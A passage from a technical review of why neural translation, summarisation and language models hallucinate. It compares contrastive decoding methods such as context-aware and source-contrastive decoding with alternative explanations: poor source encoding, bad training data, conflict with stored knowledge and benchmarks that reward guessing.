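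| Leeds | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.92 | 1.04 | 3.00 |
| relocation | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | 0.00 | 6.91 |

Ordinary decoding picks "London", which is fluent but unsupported. At λ = 0.5, "Leeds" wins because the source makes it 20 times more probable, compared with 1.25 times for "London". At any λ above about 0.6, including λ = 1, "relocation" wins because the source makes it 1,000 times more probable, even though it is still very unlikely and does not fit the sentence.

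A plausibility threshold prevents this by discarding tokens whose probability given the source is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off here is 0.05, so "relocation" is discarded. The threshold also prevents the subtraction from changing confident predictions. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the cut-off of 0.095. But the threshold discards a correct token if its probability is below the cut-off.

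Subtraction can reduce hallucinations whether or not the decoder underweighted the source, so a reduction does not prove that it did. In the earlier example of "winner" and "second highest", a halved source weight and a poor encoding both gave the correct phrase a probability of 31%. Subtraction at λ = 0.5 would make that phrase more probable than "winner" in both cases. It would also reduce errors in a model that weights the source correctly, lowering the probability of "winner" from 29% to 10%. The effect on faithful output therefore matters as much as the number of hallucinations removed.

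### Subtracting only when the model is uncertain

Van der Poel and colleagues, who link hallucination to uncertainty, apply the penalty only when the entropy of the next-token distribution reaches a threshold τ. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

They tested the method on the BBC articles in XSum, using a Transformer trained from scratch and a fine-tuned BART model. Separate language models supplied the prefix-only predictions. The thresholds were 3.56 for the Transformer and 3.60 for BART. The paper gives λ as 0.13 and 0.66, but the axis of its search plot runs only from 0.06 to 0.14, so the second value may be a misprint for 0.066.

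The next table compares the method with ordinary beam search. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, while FACTScore and FactCC use classifiers to estimate faithfulness.

| Model | Decoding | ROUGE-L | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.252 | 0.155 | 0.221 |
| Transformer | With penalty | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| BART | Ordinary | 0.372 | 0.126 | 0.232 |
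| BART | With penalty | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.227 |

The two faithfulness scores moved in opposite directions. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its classifier was trained for XSum, but they had no human ratings to check this. They also chose λ and τ using 500 articles from the test set. ROUGE-L fell by about 1% with the entropy condition, compared with 3% when the penalty applied at every step.

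The condition does not isolate hallucinations well. In one of the two models, the faithful tokens of human-written summaries had an average entropy of 3.81, above the threshold, so the penalty probably affected many of them. In the other, even the first token of a hallucinated passage averaged only 3.11, below the threshold. (The paper's text and table disagree about which model is which.)

A generated word can depend on the source without being faithful to it. In one article, a driver who said he had drunk "a couple of pints" killed a motorcyclist. With the penalty, the Transformer generated the claim that the crash "killed a couple". The word "couple" may have come from the driver's remark about the pints.

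### Weakened copies of a translation model

Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024), in *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, applied the subtraction to M2M, a family of multilingual translation models. They tested versions with 418 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 21 translation directions, all with low or medium amounts of training data. The prediction they subtract comes from an "amateur", in most cases a copy of the same model with weaker access to the source:

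- No encoder: the amateur skips cross-attention and predicts from the prefix alone.
- Uniform attention: every source position gets the same weight, so the decoder receives only an average of the encoder's vectors.
- Masked attention: the largest cross-attention weight becomes zero.
- Scaled attention: all cross-attention weights shrink to a hundredth of their size.

The table shows average COMET scores for the smaller model. It separates sentences whose ordinary translation was a hallucination from the rest, and leaves out translation between English and Pashto, where hallucinations were far more common.

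| Amateur | Originally hallucinated | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 47.4 | 77.4 |
| No encoder | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| Scaled attention | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Masked attention | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| Uniform attention | 55.5 | 74.9 |
| Scaled attention, dynamic weight | 60.7 | 77.0 |

The amateurs with the least information about the source repaired hallucinations best, as the over-reliance account predicts. Some improvement was likely anyway because the original translations were so poor. But when Waldendorf and colleagues used the complete 418-million-parameter model as the amateur for the larger one, the score on hallucinated sentences was 54.2, compared with 54.4 for ordinary decoding and 64.9 for the amateur without an encoder. Subtracting the complete model's prediction less strongly raised the score only to about 58. The benefit therefore depends largely on removing the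 source from the subtracted prediction.

The fixed subtraction also lowered the quality of translations that were not hallucinations, by about three points. Waldendorf and colleagues therefore made the weight depend on the model's confidence:

λ = 1 − (highest next-token probability)^β

With scaled attention, they set β to 0.2, which makes the weight about 0.02 when the top token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.21 when it has a probability of 0.3. Compared with the fixed weight of 0.5, dynamic weighting restored most of the lost quality but left more hallucinations.

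Results for the smaller model also differ by language group. The hallucination counts below are sums over the paper's 10 low-resource and 11 medium-resource directions, and this time they include Pashto. spBLEU is a version of BLEU designed for comparisons across languages.

| Languages | Decoding | Hallucinations | spBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Ordinary | 2,553 | 21.5 | 69.6 |
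| Low-resource | Scaled attention | 1,416 | 17.2 | 68.1 |
| Low-resource | Scaled attention, dynamic weight | 1,859 | 21.4 | 70.6 |
| Medium-resource | Ordinary | 315 | 23.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium-resource | Scaled attention | 13 | 17.7 | 76.4 |
| Medium-resource | Scaled attention, dynamic weight | 103 | 23.0 | 79.2 |

With the fixed weight, hallucinations fell by 96% in the medium-resource group but only by 45% in the low-resource group. Most of those that remained were in English-to-Pashto translations, where the count fell from 1,465 to 1,111. Subtraction can promote a correct word only if the model already gives it some probability, and this model translates poorly into Pashto. Repaired translations often still contained ordinary errors.

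The counts may exaggerate the benefit because the subtraction favours words that depend on the source, and Waldendorf and colleagues detected hallucinations partly with ALTI+, which flags translations with a low source contribution. They suggest using the method only on translations that a detector has already flagged, because it reduces quality elsewhere.

### A random source instead of none

Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, give the model a wrong source instead of no source. If a translation is detached, it should be about as probable given a random sentence x′ as given the real source x. They also subtract probabilities instead of their logarithms:

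score(y) = log [p(y | x, h) − λ p(y | x′, h)]

They set λ to 0.7. If the random source gave the same predictions as the prefix alone in the earlier example, the differences inside the brackets would be 0.22 for "London", 0.39 for "Leeds" and 0.001 for "relocation". The result can never exceed the token's ordinary probability, so an implausible token cannot be selected just because its ratio is huge, and the method needs no plausibility threshold.

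The table gives results for the M2M model with 418 million parameters. As a rough measure of hallucination, Sennrich and colleagues counted translations with a chrF2 score below 10.

| Directions | Below 10, ordinary | Below 10, random source | Average chrF2, ordinary | Average chrF2, random source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mixed, without English | 2.1% | 1.0% | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Mostly low-resource | 13.0% | 4.1% | 28.8 | 31.4 |
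| 4 high-resource | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.3 | 60.8 |

The method helped most where the model was weakest. High-resource directions had almost no severe failures to remove, and their quality fell slightly. Sennrich and colleagues had tuned λ on only one low-resource direction, so a smaller value might have avoided this loss. Their measure of severe failures also counts translations into the wrong language, which subtracting predictions made with a random source does not fix. With that subtraction alone, the number of outputs wrongly in English rose from 260 to 375, out of 57,684. Also subtracting predictions made with the wrong target language reduced it to 88.

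Waldendorf and colleagues compared the random-source method with their own on the same model. The random-source method raised COMET scores on hallucinated sentences by a similar amount, from 50.0 to 63.8, without lowering them on the others (77.3 before, 77.5 after). Because the two tests used different software and settings, they don't establish whether the random source or the subtraction of plain probabilities prevented a drop on the other sentences.

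### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied the idea to large language models and called it context-aware decoding. Their rule is

score(y) = log p(y | x, h) + α [log p(y | x, h) − log p(y | h)]

Both predictions also use the question or instruction. Dividing the score by 1 + α gives the general rule with λ = α / (1 + α), so the two rules rank tokens in the same order. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 (λ = 1/3) for summaries and α = 1 (λ = 1/2) for tasks where the source contradicts what the model has learned.

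Context-aware decoding improved summaries for all eight models tested. The table shows results for the largest LLaMA model in the study and the larger of the two FLAN-T5 models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. FactKB is a classifier that estimates factual consistency.

| Model | Decoding | CNN and Daily Mail, ROUGE-L | FactKB | XSum, ROUGE-L | FactKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
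| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 25.8 | 76.8 | 18.7 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | Context-aware | 31.8 | 87.8 | 22.0 | 66.4 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | Ordinary | 25.4 | 90.4 | 19.4 | 29.8 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | Context-aware | 27.1 | 93.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

Part of this gain may come from less random sampling. Shi and colleagues sampled the summaries, and their rule multiplies the ordinary log-probabilities by 1 + α, which concentrates probability on the top tokens. If the prediction without the article were uniform, α = 0.5 would have the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.67. They did not test whether a lower temperature alone would improve the summaries.

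Later studies with such controls reached different conclusions for different tasks. Several versions of the method work on images, including CRoPS from the previous section. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined three contrastive methods for images and found that the gains in captioning came from a constraint that narrows sampling, not from the subtraction. For questions about a text passage, Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found that lowering the temperature raised the average score by 0.2 points, while context-aware decoding raised it by 2.9.

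### Earlier output or stored knowledge

When a large language model predicts without the source, it still uses the instruction, its earlier output and facts stored in its weights. Subtracting that prediction reduces the influence of all three, so an improvement does not show which of them caused the error.

When a short answer contradicts the source document, the cause is usually the model's stored knowledge. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times it had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct before 2022, and it had not yet written anything that could have misled it. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer, context-aware decoding raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 9.6% to 37.7%. This gain is not evidence about over-reliance on previously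 generated tokens.

The MemoTrap test comes closer to testing over-reliance on previously generated tokens. Each prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in a particular word, such as "early", followed by the beginning of a proverb, such as "Better late than". The same model followed the instruction in 25.8% of cases with ordinary decoding and in 50.6% with context-aware decoding. The preceding words do pull the model towards the wrong ending, but they come from the prompt, and the proverb is itself stored knowledge.

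Translation offers a cleaner test because the source rarely contradicts a stored fact. But the subtraction also affects the first word, where it penalises common ways to start a sentence. Many detached translations go wrong at the first word, so some of the benefit may come from countering a preference for familiar openings. Applying the subtraction only from the second word onwards would help separate this effect from reduced over-reliance on previously generated words, but neither translation study tried this.

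Removing a passage can also change the instruction, since "answer using the passage" no longer makes sense without one. Lee and colleagues separated these effects by replacing only the passage with an unrelated one, or only the instruction with its opposite. Across six models, changing only the passage accounted for a median of 85% of the effect of removing it. This confirms that context-aware decoding mostly strengthens the passage's influence, but the experiment did not separate the influence of the model's stored knowledge from that of its earlier output.

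### Harm to correct answers

Lee and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. It raised the average score by 7.8 points for passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge, but lowered it by 2.1 points for ordinary passages, where 7.1% of previously correct answers became wrong. Doubling the method's strength increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points. These results suggest that models don't give the source too little weight everywhere, because if they did, the method should also help when the passage agrees with what the model already knows.

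The loss has the same cause as the "relocation" error. If the model already assigns the correct answer a high probability without the passage, adding the passage barely raises that probability, while other words from the passage gain much more. For a question about who plays Zoey in the film "I Love You, Man", the passage included "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama 3.1 answered correctly with ordinary decoding but gave "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

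As in translation, a random source did less harm. Subtracting the prediction for an unrelated passage gained 5.8 points on contradictory passages and lost only 0.3 on ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues' own method also subtracts the prediction made under an instruction to ignore the passage. It gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took about three times as long as ordinary decoding.

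Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found greater harm when the passage restated the correct answer. Context-aware decoding reduced accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 90% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 93% to 68% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 88% to 79% for Ministral 3. The lost answers had agreed with both the passage and the facts, so the method damaged output that was already faithful.

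Their results were mixed for dialogue summaries, where earlier output can mislead the model more often. AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, rose from 74.8 to 77.4 for the smaller Llama model and from 78.8 to 81.0 for the larger one, but fell from 68.9 to 64.6 for Ministral 3. AdaCAD, which subtracts less when the predictions with and without the source are similar, raised all three models' scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

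Tao and Agrawal's own method mostly avoids subtraction. At each step, it uses the prediction without the passage if that prediction is confident and the passage makes little difference. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, and applies subtraction only if that prediction is uncertain. Across six question sets, subtraction affected 1% to 2% of the tokens. In a smaller test with 100 questions from each of four sets, removing the subtraction step changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

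## Evidence for other causes

Subtracting the prediction a model makes from the prefix alone can remove hallucinations that the prefix did not cause, so even when this works, the hallucinations may have other causes. The encoder may represent the source badly, or the training data may teach the model a wrong output for it. Large language models can also rely on facts learned in training instead of the document they are given, and their training may reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

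### Failure to read the source

In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) investigated which part of a translation model fails when it hallucinates. Fandong Meng had also co-authored the margin paper with Miao, but the later paper attributes hallucinations to different components and does not cite the earlier one.

The researchers trained an English-German Transformer on a standard corpus and tested it on 7,883 sentences from TED talks. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words or word pairs with the reference, and found 652. They then used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the correct German word from a network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information needed to translate the word. Because word order differs between the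 languages, the encoder probes used the model's cross-attention weights to match English positions to German ones.

Yan and colleagues gave the decoder the reference prefix and used the model's own output layer to read predictions from each decoder layer. They repeated this after removing either self-attention or cross-attention from the layer being read. The table shows the percentage of words predicted correctly.

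| Where measured | All sentences | Hallucinated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embeddings | 39.0 | 28.6 | 10.4 |
| Encoder layer 6 | 43.4 | 31.5 | 11.9 |
| Decoder layer 5 | 59.0 | 47.7 | 11.3 |
| Decoder layer 5, no self-attention | 35.8 | 24.2 | 11.6 |
| Decoder layer 5, no cross-attention | 23.3 | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| Decoder layer 6 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 12.7 |
| Decoder layer 6, no self-attention | 23.4 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
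| Decoder layer 6, no cross-attention | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

Most of the encoder's gap is already present in the embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. The hallucinated sentences therefore seem to contain words that the model translates poorly even one at a time. Across five other kinds of text, the gap at the embeddings was even larger, averaging 15.2 points.

Yan and colleagues conclude that hallucination affects cross-attention much more than self-attention. The layer 5 results support this, since the gap nearly disappears without cross-attention but persists without self-attention. The layer 6 results are less convincing, because removing self-attention also halves the gap, and accuracy without cross-attention is too low for a large gap to be possible.

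The rule for selecting hallucinations can also flag correct but free translations, which may share almost nothing with the reference. A probe that has to predict the reference's words will do badly on these sentences too. The rule flagged 679 of 2,000 sentences from film subtitles. The encoder probes also depend on cross-attention, so faulty attention could lower their accuracy at every layer. In a version without cross-attention, which scored only whether the right words appeared, the gap grew from 7.3 points at the embeddings to 17.5 at layer 6. The encoder's later layers may therefore matter more than they appear to in the table.

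The decoder results are also consistent with the prefix contributing to hallucination. Given the correct preceding words, the model predicted 55.3% of the tokens in sentences that it had failed to translate by itself. Some of those tokens would have been predictable from the prefix alone, and Yan and colleagues did not test a prefix-only model. But a model that does this well after a correct prefix still has some information about the source sentence.

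A weak source signal would itself make the decoder rely on the prefix, as in the earlier example of "winner" and "second highest". Failure to read the source is therefore a cause of reliance on the prefix rather than a replacement for it. It does change the diagnosis, because a decoder that relies on its prefix when the source vectors are uninformative is weighting its inputs correctly. Xu and colleagues found that the source contributes as much as usual to hallucinations, but in the same way at every step, which fits this explanation.

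### Memorised and mismatched training pairs

Raunak and colleagues traced hallucinations to the training data in two ways. They first measured memorisation by training ten German-English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. If models translate a sentence much better when its pair was in their training data, they have memorised it.

The researchers then inserted a common word at the beginning of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others. This caused hallucinations in 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the others. The difference shrank to 8 versus 4 when they measured memorisation by exact matches with the reference. Memorised sentences were also odd in other ways. One of them, "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", might have been fragile even if the model had not memorised it.

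In the second experiment, they added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the resulting training data, in one of four patterns. They tested each model on 21 sentences that a model without the added pairs translated with no hallucinations:

| Added pairs | German-English | English-German |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources, different wrong translations | 7 hallucinations | 3 hallucinations |
| Different sources, 21 wrong translations used repeatedly | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data | 2 hallucinations, both copied |
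| 21 sources used repeatedly, different wrong translations | 16 repetitive outputs | 10 repetitive outputs |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong translations, word for word | The wrong translations, word for word |

BLEU on an ordinary German-English test set stayed between 33.3 and 34.0 with the added pairs and was 33.7 without them, so the damage would not have been visible in the usual score.

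The third pattern shows how bad data can make a model rely on the prefix. If a source appears with a thousand unrelated translations, it gives no information about the next word, and the training loss is lowest when the model ignores the source. In this case the data is the original cause, and the prefix account describes what the model learned from it.

The second pattern can be explained without over-reliance on previously generated tokens. The test sentences had not appeared in that model's training data, but they came from the same larger corpus as the mismatched sources. The model may have learned to produce a stock sentence for this kind of text. Its output would then depend on the source, but in the wrong way. In such cases, bad data explains the hallucinations instead of over-reliance on the prefix, and filtering like MSO's is the more direct remedy.

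One model's hallucinations can also enter another's training data, because developers often train new models on translations produced by older ones. An automatic detector found 41 likely hallucinations in 160,000 human translations. It found 120 when a model trained on those translations translated the same sources, and 688 when the training data also included the second pattern of mismatches. The detector looked for unrelated outputs that recurred with several sources, so it was well suited to finding stock sentences but missed most of the repetitive hallucinations.

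These experiments used a small corpus and only 21 test sentences. They show that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations, but do not measure what share of hallucinations they cause in ordinary systems.

### Uncertainty about the next token

Xiao and Wang (2021) proposed in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* that uncertainty is the common element in several explanations of hallucination, including reliance on language patterns. They labelled about 400 verbs from the captions of each of four image-captioning models. When prediction entropy was at most 0.8, three of the models hallucinated no verbs and the fourth hallucinated 3%. When entropy was above 4.0, the models hallucinated between 22% and 44% of the verbs.

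They found the same trend in one-sentence descriptions of Wikipedia tables. Annotators judged 99.0% of the descriptions with the lowest average entropy to be faithful, compared with 78.9% in the middle group and 41.3% in the highest. But only 46% of the descriptions in the highest group were fluent, so many of the failures there differ from the fluent, unsupported text that the prefix account is meant to explain.

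A model can rely too heavily on its prefix and still be uncertain, so it is not contradictory to blame both uncertainty and overconfidence. Entropy describes the conditional model's complete prediction, whereas Miao and colleagues' "overconfidence" describes the influence of its prefix-only part. In the example of "winner" and "second highest", the entropy over the two phrases is 0.60 when the source has its full weight. Halving that weight makes the wrong phrase more probable but barely changes the entropy, which rises to 0.62.

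If the model ignored the source completely, "winner" would have a probability of 92% and the entropy would fall to 0.27. Extreme over-reliance after a common phrase should therefore produce confident errors. Such errors were rare in the captioning models, although Xiao and Wang accept that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

They also trained groups of five models to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If all five spread their probability over the same tokens, the input may allow several good continuations. If each is confident of a different token, the training data was not enough to determine which token is right. This disagreement correlated with hallucination at 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for the average spread within each model. Penalising disagreement during beam search lowered one captioning model's rate of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the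 captions also mentioned 11% fewer objects.

Uncertainty indicates when a model is likely to hallucinate, but not why it is uncertain. The cause could be an unclear image, too little training data, or a conflict between the source and the prefix. The first two would come before reliance on the prefix, as van der Poel and colleagues' entropy-triggered penalty assumes.

### Models with and without attention

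Some researchers attribute hallucination to the architecture, arguing that attention retrieves whatever the text makes available, whether or not it is true. Sadi and colleagues tested this with five pairs of language models, each pairing a Pythia model, which uses attention, with a Mamba model of similar size, which instead compresses the preceding text into a running state. Both families had the same training data.

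The researchers asked models about 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, after giving them a text in which one line stated a false answer, such as Sydney. Each text had 9 or 31 lines, and the false line came first, in the middle or last, which made 666 items. The table shows how often each model repeated the false answer. It omits the smallest pair of models, which often could not read the false line.

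| Parameters, Pythia and Mamba | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million and 370 million | 646 | 427 |
| 1 billion and 790 million | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4 billion each | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8 billion each | 650 | 566 |

The difference remained for facts that both models in a pair had learned. With the longer text, the largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 such items and the largest Mamba model in 210. The largest Mamba model could also use information from the text when needed. It had not learned eight of the facts, but it answered seven of those correctly when a 31-line text supplied the true answer. The cause remains uncertain because the two families differ in more than attention and Mamba's results vary irregularly with size.

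This experiment shows almost the reverse of neglecting a source. The prompt used worked examples to instruct the models to answer only from the text, so "Sydney" was the faithful answer and "Canberra" the unfaithful one. The answers were at most 12 tokens long, so the models had little of their own output to rely on. The results therefore concern a different case from the one the prefix account describes, but they are evidence against any general claim that attention makes a model neglect the text it receives.

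Attention made no difference when the models had to recall facts without a text. The two largest models each answered only 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly. In the researchers' experiment on instruction-tuned models, replacing an answer's first wrong fact with the correct one reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. When the researchers asked the same 111 questions separately, the models answered only two correctly, so missing knowledge also explains the first errors. The prefix affected only what the models wrote afterwards. A source that contains the missing fact should prevent the first error if the model uses it.

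### Stored knowledge against a supplied document

A model may fail to use the source because the source contradicts what the model has learned. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) established what each of six models believed about a question, then supplied a passage that either agreed with or contradicted that belief. They told the models to answer from the passage alone. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, with accuracy about 31 points lower for implausible contradictions than for passages that agreed with its belief.

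The conflict between the document and the models' stored knowledge had little effect when the task was to copy the relevant sentence. The models could evidently find the information, so poor reading does not explain the gap. But they had to write an explanation before choosing an answer, and a first sentence based on stored knowledge could have influenced the rest. The experiment shows that stored knowledge interferes with models' use of a document, though it does not rule out that their own text also influences them.

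*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared conversations with and without an earlier answer from the model. When the models saw only a false statement and then the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. For the best-known facts they fell to about 71%, so stored knowledge and earlier output seem to reinforce each other.

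The second version also introduced the sentence with the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the models less likely to accept it. The models had already written their first answer when they saw the sentence, whereas a summariser has the source from the beginning. In a separate test, when told to use only the document, all five models followed it almost every time. Sun, Bai and Dredze may have observed much larger failures because their task was harder, requiring the models to interpret a passage rather than just repeat a name.

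Interference is also weak when a model only has to put supplied data into sentences. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some made false by swapping names, dates or places. Faithfulness averaged 4.49 for true data and 4.44 for false data on a scale from 1 to 5.

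The models did not know many of these facts, so often there was no stored knowledge to interfere. But the large models were also almost equally faithful to data they had classified as true (4.94) and as false (4.92). Kimi K3 assigned the scores and agreed well with human annotators. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, which agreed less well with them, the difference between true and false data was 0.18 instead of 0.05, so a poor choice of judge could have made the effect look more than three times as large.

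Individual errors can still be clear evidence of another cause. When the input gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. Over-reliance on previously generated tokens would not easily explain this, unless the name of the battle in the model's own sentence prompted the year.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for stored knowledge inside Llama 2, using answers that contradicted or went beyond an accurate document. For each attention head, they measured how similar each generated token's final vector was to the final vectors of the document tokens that the head attended to most. This similarity was lower in hallucinated answers for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. They attribute the drop mainly to the model losing information that the heads had retrieved, and less to heads attending to the wrong parts of the document.

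They also measured how much each feed-forward layer, the part of a Transformer that stores much of its factual knowledge, changed the prediction. The later layers changed it more in hallucinated answers. However, a feed-forward layer can also complete a common phrase, and the measure does not distinguish that from recalling a fact. Strengthening these layers, or disturbing the heads that copy from the document, made truthful answers less probable. This confirms that both matter for faithful output but does not show that they caused the original hallucinations.

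Stored knowledge therefore mainly explains hallucinations where the source contradicts a familiar fact, while over-reliance on the prefix explains different cases. Stored knowledge cannot easily explain a translation that turns a sentence about the view into praise for the staff, because no fact about the world makes the wrong version more likely.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training produces errors even from perfect data. They compare generating text with a simpler task, classifying a text as valid or as an error. A language model can do this by accepting any text whose probability is above a threshold. Without a prompt, their result is

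generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures a form of poor calibration that standard pretraining keeps small. For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is small. A model that cannot recognise the correct date must then often generate a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

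A similar bound holds when the model is given a prompt, which can include a source. If the source states the birthday and the model can read it, the misclassification rate is close to zero, so the bound no longer implies any errors. The bound matters again if the model reads the source badly, as Yan and colleagues suspect their translation model does. In that case, the statistical argument and the failure to read the source describe the same problem.

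Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations come from prefixes the model cannot complete correctly. They point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that any distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-word predictions. This shows that word-by-word generation does not make hallucination inevitable, but a particular trained model could still give its prefix too much weight. They also accept that an architecture can add errors of its own.

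"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that later training and evaluation reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, even a guess with a 10% chance of success raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so guessing is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90% confident.

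Supplying documents does not remove this incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when the documents do not settle the question. In translation and summarisation, a model can rarely answer "I don't know", but it can leave out a detail it is unsure of, and scores that compare the output with a reference may penalise the omission. The incentive cannot explain hallucinations in the older translation models, most of which learned only to predict the reference. When Wang and Sennrich trained a model on BLEU, which gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, it hallucinated less.
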